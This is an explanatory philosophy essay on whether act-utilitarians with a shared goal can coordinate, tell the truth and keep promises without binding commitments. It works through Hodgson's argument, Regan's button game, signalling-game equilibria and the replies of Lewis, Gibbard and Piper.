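# Whether act-utilitarians who know each other's goal can coordinate without promises

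## Shared goals, best responses and common knowledge

Act-utilitarianism is the moral view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent has better consequences, given what everyone else does. An act-utilitarian aims only to make things go as well as possible overall, and gives no extra weight to their own share. Two act-utilitarians who agree about what counts as good therefore put the same value on every outcome. If each also knows this about the other, it is hard to see why they would need promises. People usually ask for a promise from someone who might later prefer to do something else, but these two always prefer the same outcomes.

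In 1967, D. H. Hodgson contended that a practice of promising could not even get started among act-utilitarians who know each other's goal, and philosophers have argued about the case since. Much of the argument concerns the difference between knowing what another agent wants and knowing what it will do. An agent can be certain of its partner's aims and still not know whether the partner will turn left or right, so that certainty may not be enough when the best act depends on which way the partner turns.

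### Right acts and rational acts

"Better consequences" can mean the consequences an act in fact has or those the agent could reasonably expect. In his defence of act-utilitarianism in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart proposed a separate word for each. He calls an act "right" if it in fact produces the best results, and "rational" if it is likely to produce them on the evidence the agent has. More exactly, the rational agent weights the value of each possible result by its probability, so a small chance of an excellent result may count for less than a good chance of a decent one. In one of Smart's examples, a man jumps into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and saves a drowning man who turns out to be Hitler. The rescue was wrong in Smart's sense, though the motive was good. It was presumably also rational, given what the rescuer knew when he jumped.

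Objective act-utilitarianism requires an agent to do what is in fact best, and subjective act-utilitarianism requires it to do what is best on its evidence. Regan (1980) uses the objective form in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. He says that an agent "satisfies" a theory when it actually does what the theory requires, so trying hard is not enough. The two forms require the same act of an agent who knows all the relevant facts, but their requirements can differ when the agent doesn't know some of them, such as how other people will act.

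The phrase "given what everyone else does" also needs explaining. Suppose that a project worth 110 units of good needs sixty participants, that a hundred people could join, and that anyone who stays out can produce 1 unit of good alone. Ninety-nine have joined, and the last person, whom Regan calls Jones, must decide whether to join them. Peter Singer and others have suggested that an act-utilitarian should count each participant's share of the credit. By that count, Jones should join, because his share would be a hundredth of 110, or 1.1 units, which is more than the 1 unit he could produce alone. He should do so even though the project already has thirty-nine more people than it needs. Regan rejects this reading in favour of the standard one, which considers only the difference that Jones's own act makes. The project will succeed with or without him, so he does more good by staying out.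 On the standard reading, an act-utilitarian treats the behaviour of people he cannot influence as a fixed part of the situation.

### Whiff and Poof

Agents are in a common-payoff game when they all value every outcome identically. *Multiagent Systems*, a textbook by Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), defines it formally as a game in which u<sub>i</sub>(*a*) = u<sub>j</sub>(*a*) for every combination of actions *a* and every pair of agents *i* and *j*, where u is an agent's payoff. It is also called a "team game" or "pure coordination game". Two act-utilitarians with the same view of the good are always in such a game, because both value each outcome by the total good it contains.

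Regan's central example is a common-payoff game with two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button and can push it or not, and neither can influence the other's choice. Each number is the value of the resulting state of the world.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

This table alone does not show what act-utilitarianism requires of Whiff, because Whiff should push if Poof pushes and not otherwise. We can still check, for each combination of actions, whether either agent ought to have acted differently.

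A pattern that passes this check is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, meaning that no agent could do better by changing its own choice alone. Both agents pushing is an equilibrium, because the value would drop from 10 to 0 if either Whiff or Poof alone held back. Neither pushing is also an equilibrium, because the value would drop from 6 to 0 if either alone pushed. Both agents would prefer 10 to 6, but getting there requires both to change, and each controls only its own choice. If only one pushes, the pattern is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise the value from 0 by matching the other.

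*On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* points out that in any common-payoff game, the joint strategy that is best for everyone is an equilibrium, because nobody can improve on it. The better pattern is therefore stable. But the worse pattern is also an equilibrium, and Regan uses this fact to prove that act-utilitarianism permits the worse outcome.

Suppose that Whiff has to choose without seeing what Poof does. The subjective form of the theory then needs a probability. Let *p* be the probability, in Whiff's estimation, that Poof pushes. Pushing yields 10 if Poof pushes and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 10*p*. Not pushing yields 6 if Poof does not push and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 6(1 − *p*). Pushing is the better choice when

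10*p* > 6(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 6/16 = 3/8.

Below that threshold, Whiff should not push the button. If he puts the probability at a quarter, for example, pushing is worth 2.5 and not pushing is worth 4.5. He still wants the 10 and knows that Poof wants it too, but pushing would be irrational.

The threshold is below one half because the outcome is better if both agents push than if neither does. An agent who thinks its partner is equally likely to push or not will therefore push, since pushing has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has an expected value of 3. Regan considers this solution but objects that nothing in the description of the case makes Poof's two acts equally likely. If the even odds merely express Whiff's ignorance, they have no bearing on what an objective theory requires. A subjective theory can take them into account, but then someone has to explain why Whiff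 should set the probability that Poof pushes at one half rather than one quarter.

There is also a third equilibrium, in which both agents randomise, each pushing with probability 3/8. When Poof does this, Whiff's two acts have the same expected value, so Whiff cannot gain by switching between them or changing the mix. The same is true for Poof when Whiff does it. The expected value of this equilibrium is 10 × 3/8 = 3.75, which is worse than the 6 they would get by never pushing. The loss comes from mismatches, since exactly one agent pushes in 30 cases out of 64, or nearly half the time. The equilibrium is also fragile, because if Whiff came to think Poof even slightly more likely than 3/8 to push, he would do best to push for certain.

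### What common knowledge adds

Whiff's trouble might come from knowing too little about Poof's mind. If so, the remedy would be for each to know everything about the other's aims and reasoning ability, and for each to know that the other knows it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge from common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, each might still think she is the only one who knows. When one student then tells the whole class that the instructor told him so, the fact becomes common knowledge, even though every student already knew it.

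Suppose Whiff and Poof have common knowledge of the table and of each other's rationality, in the sense that each chooses whatever has the highest expected value given their own beliefs. Whiff may expect Poof to push, believing that Poof expects Whiff to push because Poof thinks Whiff expects Poof to push, and so on. Whiff should then push. Poof may go through the same chain with "not push" at every step, and should then not push. The result is 0, even though neither has made a mistake about the payoffs or about anyone's rationality at any level of the chain.

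Game theorists call a choice "rationalizable" if an agent could make it without violating common knowledge of rationality. In the button case, both choices are rationalizable for both agents, so all four outcomes in the table remain possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different two-player game, with some conflict of interest, in which all four combinations are also possible. Removing the conflict does not by itself reduce the number of possible outcomes.

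The economist Thomas Schelling described an everyday version of the problem. A man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not agreed where to meet. Each wants to go wherever the other is going, which is wherever the other expects to find them. The couple know each other's wishes, but they also need an expectation about a place. Common knowledge that both were going to, say, the second floor would be enough, but they cannot derive this knowledge of what they will do just from the fact that both want to meet and both are rational. Schelling still thought their chances were good, because some meeting place was likely to seem obvious to each of them, and each was likely to see that it was obvious to the other too.

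Many readers will find the 10 in the table obvious in the same way and expect Whiff and Poof to push, and perhaps they would. But obviousness is not part of the definition of act-utilitarianism, and philosophers disagree about whether act-utilitarians are entitled to rely on it.

### Promises with and without temptation

Promises have a more familiar use where people's aims conflict. The standard model of this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version with caps instead of prisoners. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each must decide whether to hand theirs over or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's cap at 2 and the pair at 3. In the table, Bill's payoff comes before Rose's.

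| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bill gets 1 more by keeping his cap, whatever Rose does, and the same holds for Rose. If both keep their caps, which is the game's only equilibrium, they get 1 each, but a swap would give them 2 each. Better information would not help, because Bill would be just as tempted to keep his cap even if he were certain that Rose would hand hers over. A promise to swap is useful here only if it can overcome that temptation.

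Now suppose Bill and Rose are act-utilitarians who care only about the sum of their payoffs. A swap is worth 4, a one-sided gift 3, and no gift 2. Giving adds 1 to the total whatever the other person does, so both give, and neither needs to know the other's plans. Sharing a goal removes their dilemma completely, but it doesn't solve the problem facing Whiff and Poof, who shared a goal from the beginning.

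If Whiff is confident that Poof will push, he already has enough reason to push too and no temptation to do otherwise. A promise between them could help only by convincing each that the probability of the other pushing is above 3/8. It could not change the stakes, because Regan stipulates that nobody's disappointment affects the values in the table. Whiff should therefore keep an agreement to push if Poof keeps it, and break it if Poof does.

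An ordinary promise gives the hearer grounds to expect an act and the speaker a reason to do it. Owens (2006), in *A Simple Theory of Promising*, reports a widespread view that promises exist for the sake of the hearer's expectation, because people want correct information about how others will act and can get it by accepting promises. There is less agreement about the speaker's reason. According to some of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), speakers have the power to bind themselves just by promising. Others trace the obligation to a social practice of promising, or to the expectations the promise has raised in the hearer. Act-utilitarians have usually appealed to these expectations. In the simplest version of their account, as Liberman (2020) describes it in *Consequentialism and Promises*, a speaker ought to keep a promise because, and only so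 far as, meeting the hearer's expectations does more good than disappointing them.

Liberman gives the example of a promise to drive someone to the airport. The passenger counts on the lift because she supposes that a driver who has promised one has a reason to come, so she makes no other arrangements. The driver then has a strong reason to turn up, since the passenger may otherwise miss her flight.

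## Hodgson's argument that mutual expectations cannot start

The airport driver has a reason to turn up because the passenger is counting on him, and she is counting on him because she supposes he has a reason to. David Hodgson based an objection to act-utilitarianism on this mutual dependence in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). He argued that among act-utilitarians neither the reason nor the expectation could arise first, so promises and ordinary statements of fact would never give anyone grounds for expecting anything.

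Hodgson's assumptions look favourable to act-utilitarianism. Everyone in his imagined society is a highly rational act-utilitarian and knows that everyone else is too. He claimed that acting on the act-utilitarian principle would probably have worse consequences than acting on more specific moral rules, even if nobody ever misapplied it. His charge therefore doesn't depend on the more familiar complaint that people who try to follow act-utilitarianism will miscalculate or favour themselves. According to Regan, Hodgson's claim also covers people who have common knowledge of the consequences of the patterns of behaviour open to them.

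### The argument about truth-telling

Suppose a north road and a south road lead into town, and exactly one of them is open each day. Today it is the north road. Ann has seen this, but Ben, who is about to set off, has not. Both want only for Ben to take the open road.

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 15* (2009), which also circulate online as *Summary* (2015), break Hodgson's argument into eleven steps. Condensed a little and applied to Ann and Ben, it goes like this:

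1. Ann tells the truth only if doing so has the best consequences.
2. Telling the truth has the best consequences only if Ben has reason to expect it. If he were going to take the opposite road from the one she names, she would do better to name the wrong one.
3. So Ann has reason to tell the truth only if she thinks Ben expects it.
4. Ben knows how Ann decides, so he has reason to expect the truth only if he believes that she thinks he expects it.
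5. He has no reason to believe this, because until he has formed an expectation, she has no grounds for thinking that he has one.
6. So Ben does not expect the truth, and Ann has no reason to tell it.
7. Act-utilitarians themselves regard the loss of communication as very bad. By their own standard, then, very bad consequences follow when everyone adopts their principle perfectly.

Ordinary speakers and hearers can escape this circle. A speaker may think that lying is wrong whether or not anyone believes her, and a hearer who knows this has a reason to trust her that does not depend on his own trust. Ann does not think lying is wrong in itself. Her only reason for saying "north" is its effect on Ben, which depends on how he will take it.

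### The argument about promises

Hodgson's argument about promises takes up only pages 39 to 42 of his book, according to Narveson (1971) in *Promising, Expecting, and Utility*. It has the same structure as the argument about truth-telling, except that the passenger's expectation is now about something the driver will do later.

An act-utilitarian driver's promise gives him a reason to go to the airport only if the passenger is relying on it. She will rely on it only if she thinks it has made him more likely to come. But she knows that the promise makes him more likely to come only if he thinks she is relying on it, and he knows that she knows this. So neither can form an expectation without first attributing one to the other. If the drive were the best use of his afternoon anyway, he would come whether or not he had promised.

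Adrian Piper, in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, extends the argument to every act whose value depends partly on whether it fulfils or disappoints someone's expectations. People will expect such an act only if it is the best one available, and it will be the best only if they expect it. She concludes, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that such an act "can never be performed" in a society of publicly acknowledged act-utilitarians.

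Hodgson made a separate argument about a single act-utilitarian living among rational, tolerant people who reject his principle but know that he follows it. *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (Sumner 1969) restates the argument as the claim that this person, by accepting the principle and applying it correctly, would sometimes prevent good consequences that were otherwise possible.

### Ann and Ben as players in a signalling game

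In a signalling game, one player knows something and sends a message, and the other sees the message and acts. In Ann and Ben's game, either the north road or the south road is open, with equal probability. Ann knows which one is open and sends the message "north" or "south". Ben then takes one of the roads. Both get 1 if he takes the open road and 0 if he does not.

Ann can name the open road, name the closed one, or choose what to say without regard to which road is open, for example by tossing a coin or saying "north" every day. Ben can take the road she names, take the other one, or ignore what she says. The table gives the expected payoff, which is the same for Ann and Ben.

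| | Ben takes the road Ann names | Ben takes the other road | Ben ignores Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann names the open road** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Ann names the closed road** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Ann's words are unconnected with the roads** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Three of these cells are equilibria. In the truthful equilibrium, Ann names the open road, Ben takes it, and they get 1. In the inverted equilibrium, Ann always names the closed road, Ben always takes the other one, and they also get 1. Since 1 is the highest payoff in the game, neither could gain by changing in either case. In the babbling equilibrium, Ann's words carry no information, Ben ignores them, and they get 1/2. Neither can gain by changing alone, because Ben would ignore anything else Ann said and would learn nothing about the roads by listening to her.

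The other cells are unstable. For instance, if Ann named the open road and Ben ignored her, he could raise the payoff from 1/2 to 1 by listening.

Nobody in the inverted equilibrium has a false belief about the roads, though it may look like a society of liars. When Ann says "north", Ben correctly concludes that the south road is open. A visitor who speaks ordinary English would get lost at first, then work out that "north" means south there. Inverted speech is another language, in which the two words have exchanged meanings. It works as well as English, and Ann and Ben's aims favour neither language, requiring only that they both use the same one.

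The game also gives a precise version of Ann's difficulty. Let *b* be the probability, in her estimation, that Ben will take the road she names, and *r* the probability that he will take the other one. With the remaining probability, 1 − *b* − *r*, he ignores her and has an even chance of being right. Naming the open road is then worth *b* + (1 − *b* − *r*)/2, and naming the closed road is worth *r* + (1 − *b* − *r*)/2. The difference is

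*b* − *r*.

Ann should tell the truth if *b* is larger and invert it if *r* is larger. If they are equal, it makes no difference what she says, and this is Hodgson's impasse. Any difference between them gives her a reason to choose one over the other, which is why Peter Singer and J. L. Mackie replied to Hodgson that a slight tendency towards truth would be enough.

The babbling equilibrium does not require Ben to suspect Ann of anything because, as Regan points out, a hearer can ignore a remark without wondering whether it is true. He adds that if people had never established verbal communication, they would make noises from motives other than communication, such as enjoying the sensation in the throat. A hearer would then be right to ignore them. Piper also doubts that any communication would be possible under Hodgson's conditions, since truth-telling presupposes shared expectations about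 how people use words.

### Whether shared goals rule out trust

Hodgson's argument can support either the weaker conclusion that a shared goal, together with rationality and knowledge of both, does not guarantee that people will trust each other's words, or the stronger conclusion that it prevents them from doing so. The babbling equilibrium establishes the weaker conclusion, since Ben may ignore everything Ann says even though they want the same thing, know that they do, and make no mistakes.

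The truthful equilibrium is a counterexample to the stronger claim. In it, Ann tells the truth because Ben will believe her, and Ben believes her because she tells the truth. Each does what act-utilitarianism requires given what the other does, and this remains true when each knows that the other is an act-utilitarian. Their expectations are circular, but two conditions that depend on each other can both hold. Piper's premises allow an act to be both the best available and the one people expect, or to be neither, so it does not follow from them that nobody will ever perform it.

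The numbered version of the argument goes wrong between steps 5 and 6. Step 5 states that nothing Hodgson has told us gives Ben a reason to expect the truth. Unless Hodgson has told us everything Ben knows, it doesn't follow that Ben has no such expectation. David Lewis made this objection, accusing Hodgson in his PhilArchive abstract of tacitly assuming that the utilitarians have no premises except the ones Hodgson gives them.

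Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, credits Hodgson with first noticing the puzzle in games like the one Whiff and Poof play, and illustrates it with two footballers. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 per cent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. The day before the match, their coach tells them both to go right. One player replies that going right is a good move only if his teammate does the same, and that the coach has given neither of them a reason to do so. He is right that their shared wish to score does not by itself make the coach's instruction a reason to go right, though his reply sounds perverse because most people would simply do as the coach said.

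Promises also have more than one equilibrium. Regan's *On Preferences and Promises* (1985) describes two act-utilitarian friends, Damon and Pythias, who agree on Friday to have lunch at a Greek restaurant on Monday. Without an agreement, each would expect the other to be there only as often as his usual habits suggest, which would not make the trip worthwhile just for the company. With an agreement, each may think the other much more likely to come, which makes the trip worthwhile. Regan puts the required probability at roughly 50 per cent, so Pythias can sensibly set out even though he knows that Damon would stay in bed if he had a hangover.

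Both sets of expectations are stable and consistent with act-utilitarianism. The remaining puzzle is how exchanging a few words on Friday could move the friends from one set to the other. Regan thinks this is an empirical question about the particular people. Some groups of act-utilitarians may have a way of doing it and others may not, but he sees no logical reason why every group should lack one.

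### The proposal to form a habit

Act-utilitarians who see how useful communication is might try to create it by making a habit of telling the truth. Hodgson argued that this would be "a partial rejection" of their principle, because they would be training themselves to do acts they know act-utilitarianism does not justify. They could do this only by resolving not to apply the principle to those acts.

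This answer does not work for Ann and Ben. Suppose they begin in the babbling equilibrium and Ann decides to name the open road every morning. As long as Ben ignores her, her words make no difference to where he goes, so telling the truth does as much good as anything else she could say and act-utilitarianism permits it. Suppose also that Ben learns each evening which road was open. After twenty days, he will have seen her be right twenty times, which would happen by luck about once in a million. If he starts listening, telling the truth becomes the best thing she can do, and act-utilitarianism requires it. At no point has she had to set the principle aside. If she thinks there is any chance that Ben will notice the pattern, she even has an act-utilitarian reason to begin, provided that speaking costs her nothing. (Naming the closed road for twenty days would work just as well.)

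Hodgson might reply that Ben is not entitled to learn from those twenty days, because Ben knows that Ann is an act-utilitarian and that act-utilitarians have no reason to be truthful. Hodgson does reason this way about punishment. Suppose an act-utilitarian ruler, whom Regan calls Rex, would punish only to deter later crimes. If there will be exactly *n* opportunities for crime, punishing a crime at the last one deters nobody, so Rex will not do it. Everyone knows this, so punishing a crime at the second-to-last opportunity cannot make anyone expect punishment at the last, and Rex will not do that either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier opportunity, so Rex never punishes anyone.

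Regan objects that this assumes what Hodgson needs to prove. If Rex did punish the first offender, people might well begin to expect more punishment. Hodgson tacitly rules this out by treating people who know that Rex is an act-utilitarian as if nothing he did could change their expectations. But someone who knows a thing on good evidence is normally open to contrary evidence. And if people's expectations really were fixed, punishment would achieve nothing and act-utilitarianism would be right to forbid it. Likewise, if nothing Ann says or does could affect what Ben expects, she loses nothing by not trying. If something could, Hodgson has not shown that she must fail.

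Success is less likely in a large society than between two people who meet every day. Regan argues that where people generally ignore agreements, one person who keeps one of hers will hardly change what anybody expects, and she may lose something if the other party does not keep it too. Norbert Hoerster suggested considering the effect of her keeping all her agreements instead. Regan replies that this might convince her friends and family but not people she deals with only occasionally. He also doubts that act-utilitarianism can require her to keep them all. If Whiff knows that he will break his later agreements whatever he does now, keeping today's may do no good, and he faces the same coordination problem with his future self that he faces with Poof.

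Piper reports a suggestion from John Rawls that act-utilitarians might remember rules of thumb, such as telling the truth, from the society that preceded theirs, and carry on following them. They would then not have to start from nothing. Piper questions how they could publicly adopt those rules. An express agreement to adopt them would already be an agreement of the kind in dispute, but Ann and Ben would not need one. If each remembers how people used to speak and expects the other to go on as before, they are already in the truthful equilibrium, and each has an act-utilitarian reason to stay there.

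Hodgson's answer is much stronger when the habit covers cases in which a lie would do more good. The lecture notes in *Summary* give the example of telling someone that they look lovely in a hat. A person with a firm habit of honesty will sometimes tell the truth in such a case and do less good than they could have, so that act is wrong by act-utilitarian standards. The same is true of a firm habit of keeping promises. Liberman points out that a useful convention of promising can give people grounds for their expectations and so break the circle, but it does not provide an act-utilitarian reason to keep a promise when breaking it would be better overall. A more flexible habit, with exceptions for such cases, would not conflict with act-utilitarianism, but the lecture notes suggest that it might be less valuable, because a promise with those exceptions is closer to a prediction.

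However, even a rigid habit may be worth forming, and forming it can then be right even though some of the acts it leads to are wrong. The comparison in the notes is with loving one's children. Parents who love their children will sometimes give them a small benefit when they could have given a stranger a much larger one. An act-utilitarian has to count that as a mistake, but may still think the world would be much worse if parents did not love their children. It is therefore misleading for Hodgson to describe forming such a habit as rejecting the principle, since the parents only give up consulting it on every occasion.

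### What Hodgson's conclusion would show

Even if Hodgson were right that a society of perfect act-utilitarians could not communicate, act-utilitarianism would not obviously be false. It is a view about which acts are right, and it does not include the claim that everyone's believing it would have good consequences. As *Summary* observes, Hodgson's result would show only that if the view is true, we should not believe it, or at least not always live by it. An act-utilitarian could accept this without contradiction, because if teaching people to value honesty for its own sake would do more good than teaching them act-utilitarianism, act-utilitarianism recommends teaching them to value honesty.

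That defence will not satisfy philosophers who think a moral theory must be able to serve as a society's public standard. Piper, one of the severest critics on this point, concludes that the idea of an ideal society of publicly acknowledged act-utilitarians is incoherent. But her conclusion depends on the strong form of Hodgson's argument, so it fails if the truthful equilibrium is possible.

Regan thinks an adequate theory should ensure useful practices such as keeping agreements, not merely allow them. Someone who accepts this standard can object to act-utilitarianism without claiming that communication is impossible. For example, Ann and Ben can each do what is best on their evidence every morning, given what the other is doing, and Ben can still end up on the closed road half the time.

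## Lewis's reply that agents know more than each other's goal

In "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972), David Lewis objects that Hodgson's utilitarians reason only from the premises Hodgson gives them. Real agents know much more, and neither rationality nor act-utilitarianism forbids them to use it. Lewis's reply relies on the kind of knowledge Ben has after twenty accurate reports from Ann, which he could not have worked out from her goal.

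A chess player knows that her opponent wants to win. If they have played fifty times, she may also know that he always opens with the king's pawn. His habit doesn't follow from the rules of chess or from his wish to win, but she would be foolish to ignore it.

### The red and green buttons

Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, recounts Lewis's example before attacking it. Two rational act-utilitarians in separate rooms must each press a red or a green button. The result is best only if both press the same colour. Suppose one has pressed red and sends the other a message saying so.

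Let *t* be the probability the listener assigns to the message being true. Pressing red then produces a match with probability *t*, and pressing green with probability 1 − *t*, so he should press red if *t* is above one half. On Hodgson's account, he has no reason to think *t* is above or below one half. Lewis answers that the two may also know that each of them is truthful about what they know whenever it is best to give the other true beliefs about it. A true belief is plainly best here, so the listener can trust the message and press red. The speaker can foresee this, which gives her a reason to name the right colour.

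Lewis limited this extra premise to cases in which a true belief does the most good, so nobody who acts on it has to do less good than they could. A rule of always telling the truth would sometimes conflict with act-utilitarianism, as with the compliment about the hat.

The premise does not follow from act-utilitarianism either, since two act-utilitarians could just as consistently have a history of naming the wrong colour and correcting for it. But Lewis only has to show that act-utilitarians can have a non-circular reason to be truthful, which Hodgson denied, according to Lewis's abstract on PhilArchive. Their reason here is not circular, because the listener's evidence about earlier messages does not depend on what he expects of this one.

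He doesn't need much evidence. Suppose he starts with no idea how often the speaker tells the truth and treats every frequency from never to always as equally likely. If *k* of her first *n* messages turn out true, the probability that the next one is true is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After one true message, that probability is two thirds, and after nine out of nine it is ten elevenths.

### Precedent and salience

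Lewis had already worked out a theory of such expectations in his first book, *Convention* (1969). One of its examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes. If two people wanted to keep talking and both called back, each got a busy signal. If both waited, the conversation did not resume. Residents came to expect that the original caller would call back, though the opposite rule would have worked equally well.

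Roughly, Lewis calls a regularity a convention if nearly everyone in a group follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided the others do. There must also be another regularity that they would have preferred to follow if the others had followed it. All of this must be common knowledge in the group.

A convention can grow out of a single success. Suppose Ruth rings Tom, the line goes dead, and the same thing happened last week:

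1. Last week Ruth had made the call, she rang back, and they went on talking.
2. She remembers this and supposes that Tom does too.
3. Tom needs some clue to what she will do now. She expects him to think of last week and conclude that she will ring.
4. If he concludes that, he will wait, so she should ring.
5. She rings and gets through, and next time they will have two precedents instead of one.

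In Hodgson's circle, what Ben expects now depends on what Ann expects now, and the other way round. In Oberlin, people expect the convention to be followed today because it was followed in last week's call, and that expectation makes it sensible to follow. Each call that follows the convention then adds to the evidence for expecting the same next week.

Lewis thinks precedent works because it makes one option salient, meaning that the option stands out and each person expects the other to notice that it does. An option can also stand out without precedent, as with Schelling's couple in the department store, so people can sometimes coordinate on the first occasion. Schelling and Hodgson both thought that players could succeed in such games only by departing in some way from the usual principles of individual rationality. Sugden reports that David Gauthier disagreed in 1975, proposing that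 each player can redescribe the choice as one between going for the option that stands out and ignoring what stands out.

Suppose there are ten possible meeting places and ignoring salience means picking one at random. If both people go to the conspicuous place, they are sure to meet. If either picks at random, they meet with probability one tenth, whatever the other does. So going to the conspicuous place is never worse than picking at random, and is much better if the other person does the same. But the redescription leaves out other methods that would work if both people used them, such as going to the least conspicuous place. Gauthier's argument therefore gives each person a good reason to prefer salience to chance, but someone who expected the other to use one of those methods would have a better reason to use it too.

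### Gibbard's tennis players

Allan Gibbard defended agreements between act-utilitarians in his Harvard dissertation of 1971 and again in "Act-Utilitarian Agreements" (1978). Piper describes an example from the dissertation in which two act-utilitarians have agreed to play tennis. Each will go to the courts if and only if he thinks the other is likely enough to go.

Some invented numbers show how likely that has to be. Let a game be worth 4 units of good in total and let each wasted trip cost 1. If the other player comes with probability *p*, going is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*). Staying at home is worth −*p*, because an act-utilitarian counts the other player's wasted trip as well as his own. Going is better when

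4*p* − (1 − *p*) > −*p*, that is, when *p* > 1/6.

Without an agreement, the chance of finding the other player at the courts at four o'clock on a given Tuesday might be one in a hundred, so neither should go. Gibbard also assumes that both players know how often people in their society have kept such agreements in the past. If people have kept eight out of ten, each player can put *p* at about 0.8, so both should go. The agreement has changed the expected consequences of going, even though neither player gives promises any weight in themselves. Gibbard concludes that act-utilitarians would keep most of the agreements they would find it desirable to keep.

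He also considered a society that had only just converted to act-utilitarianism. Some people would keep an agreement in order to teach others what to expect of them, which Gibbard called the teaching effect. Suppose the tennis players have no record to judge by and each puts *p* at one tenth. Going is then worth −0.5 and staying at home −0.1, so going loses 0.4 units on the day. But if they could rely on each other, they might play fifty games over the next year, worth 200 units. If turning up today makes that even one percentage point more likely, it adds 2 units, five times the loss. The calculation assumes that the absent player will hear about the visit.

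If a player would have gone to the courts without an agreement, his presence there is no evidence that he keeps agreements. Gibbard therefore required that the act have the best consequences only because the players had agreed on it.

### Piper's objection

Piper replies that Lewis and Gibbard answer an easier question than the one Hodgson asked. Gibbard explains why someone should keep a tennis date by assuming a history of kept agreements, and Lewis explains why someone should believe a message by assuming that people are truthful. Hodgson wanted to know whether act-utilitarians could have such a history. He wrote about truth-telling and promise-keeping as general practices, and Piper thinks we must settle whether those practices are possible before we discuss particular tennis dates.

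She also denies that the problem is a choice between two options, the courts and home. Two act-utilitarians who have no grounds for believing each other's words face what she calls "a nearly unlimited number of possibilities", including walking the dog, breaking a window and doing a headstand. None is more probable than any other, so they have no table of payoffs to fill in. If both happened to arrive at the courts, they would not see this as solving a problem, because they had never had a definite problem in mind. In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, she concludes that no precedent could establish itself in such a society.

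The number of options seems to matter less than Piper supposes. She concedes too much when she grants that two fully rational agents could coordinate if the courts and home really were the only options, since each would work through the same table and expect the other to reach the same answer. Lewis's example has only two buttons, but the same reasoning gives both people equal reason to press green or red. If each tosses a coin, they match only half the time. They need to know some difference between the options, and if they know one, having many options does little harm. The words "the courts at four" pick out one plan among thousands, provided the players may consider what people who said such things have done before.

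Piper denies that act-utilitarians may rely on their old expectations of each other. In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, she responds to Rawls's suggestion about remembered rules of thumb. She argues that people used to follow those rules when most of the people around them were not utilitarians, and that this majority is now gone. Everyone now knows that everyone will follow a rule only when doing so is best. She concludes that they must suspend their old expectations until they find out which acts are best, which they cannot do without expectations.

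This is a fair point about promises that people used to keep even when breaking them would have done more good, but it is much weaker where people only need to coordinate. Imagine a country whose drivers all convert to act-utilitarianism overnight. Each still has an excellent reason to drive on the usual side of the road, because that side was best yesterday only because others drove on it, and none of them has a reason to switch. The conversion could leave them with no idea what to do only if it made them think others were exactly as likely to drive on the left as on the right, and they would still know how the others drive after changing their moral theory.

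Piper has a separate argument against the teaching effect. Hodgson had denied that one kept promise would lead anybody to expect another. She thinks this denial was a tactical mistake, because if keeping a promise could ever have the best consequences, it would set a precedent and go far toward establishing a convention. She argues instead that keeping a promise could not have the best consequences. If a man has promised to go to the courts and happens to go, his going might do some good apart from the promise, perhaps by giving him exercise. But his going *as the keeping of a promise* is best only if it meets someone's expectations, and nobody had any. Onlookers may learn to expect him at the courts when the weather is good, but she thinks they learn nothing about promises.

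Onlookers can also count how often people turn up. They may notice that people who have said they will come do so on three days in ten, while others come on one day in a hundred. This is a good reason to think that people who have promised are more likely to come, whether or not those who came were doing what was best. Piper treats an expectation about an act-utilitarian as something one must derive from the merits of the act. Lewis's point was that people can also base expectations on behaviour.

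In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper demands that a refutation of Hodgson show how truth-telling and promise-keeping could arise from utilitarian reasoning alone. Lewis does not show this, and it is doubtful that anyone could, because the inverted language serves act-utilitarian aims as well as the truthful one does. Lewis refutes Hodgson's claim that perfect act-utilitarians must lose the benefits of communication, but he does not explain how they came to have them.

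Piper's point about countless possibilities also partly holds. Lewis accepted in *Convention* that any series of past cases fits many different regularities. After three dropped calls in Oberlin, for example, the person who rang back might each time have been the original caller, the older person and the one with the longer surname. Lewis thought precedents work because people mostly notice the same analogies. Two agents with the same goal and the same memories could still fail to coordinate if they generalised from those memories differently.

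Amadae (2018), in *Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics*, raises the question of origins against Lewis's account of language, objecting that it relies on people who are already "habitually truthful" and so assumes what it needs to explain. She also doubts that language could rest on coordination when interests so often conflict, and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Heath. A builder calls out "block" or "slab", and his assistant brings what he asks for. If the builder is paid by the hour and the assistant earns a fixed sum for the job, the builder gains by sometimes calling for the wrong thing, and his words lose their meaning. Act-utilitarians don't have this difficulty, because the builder would count the assistant's wasted effort as a loss, so only the objection about origins applies to them.

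### How learners can start to signal

Lewis introduced signalling games in *Convention*, and later writers used them to study how signalling could begin. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who brought many of the results together in *Signals* (2010), asked what would happen if the players had no language, no precedents and no beliefs about each other.

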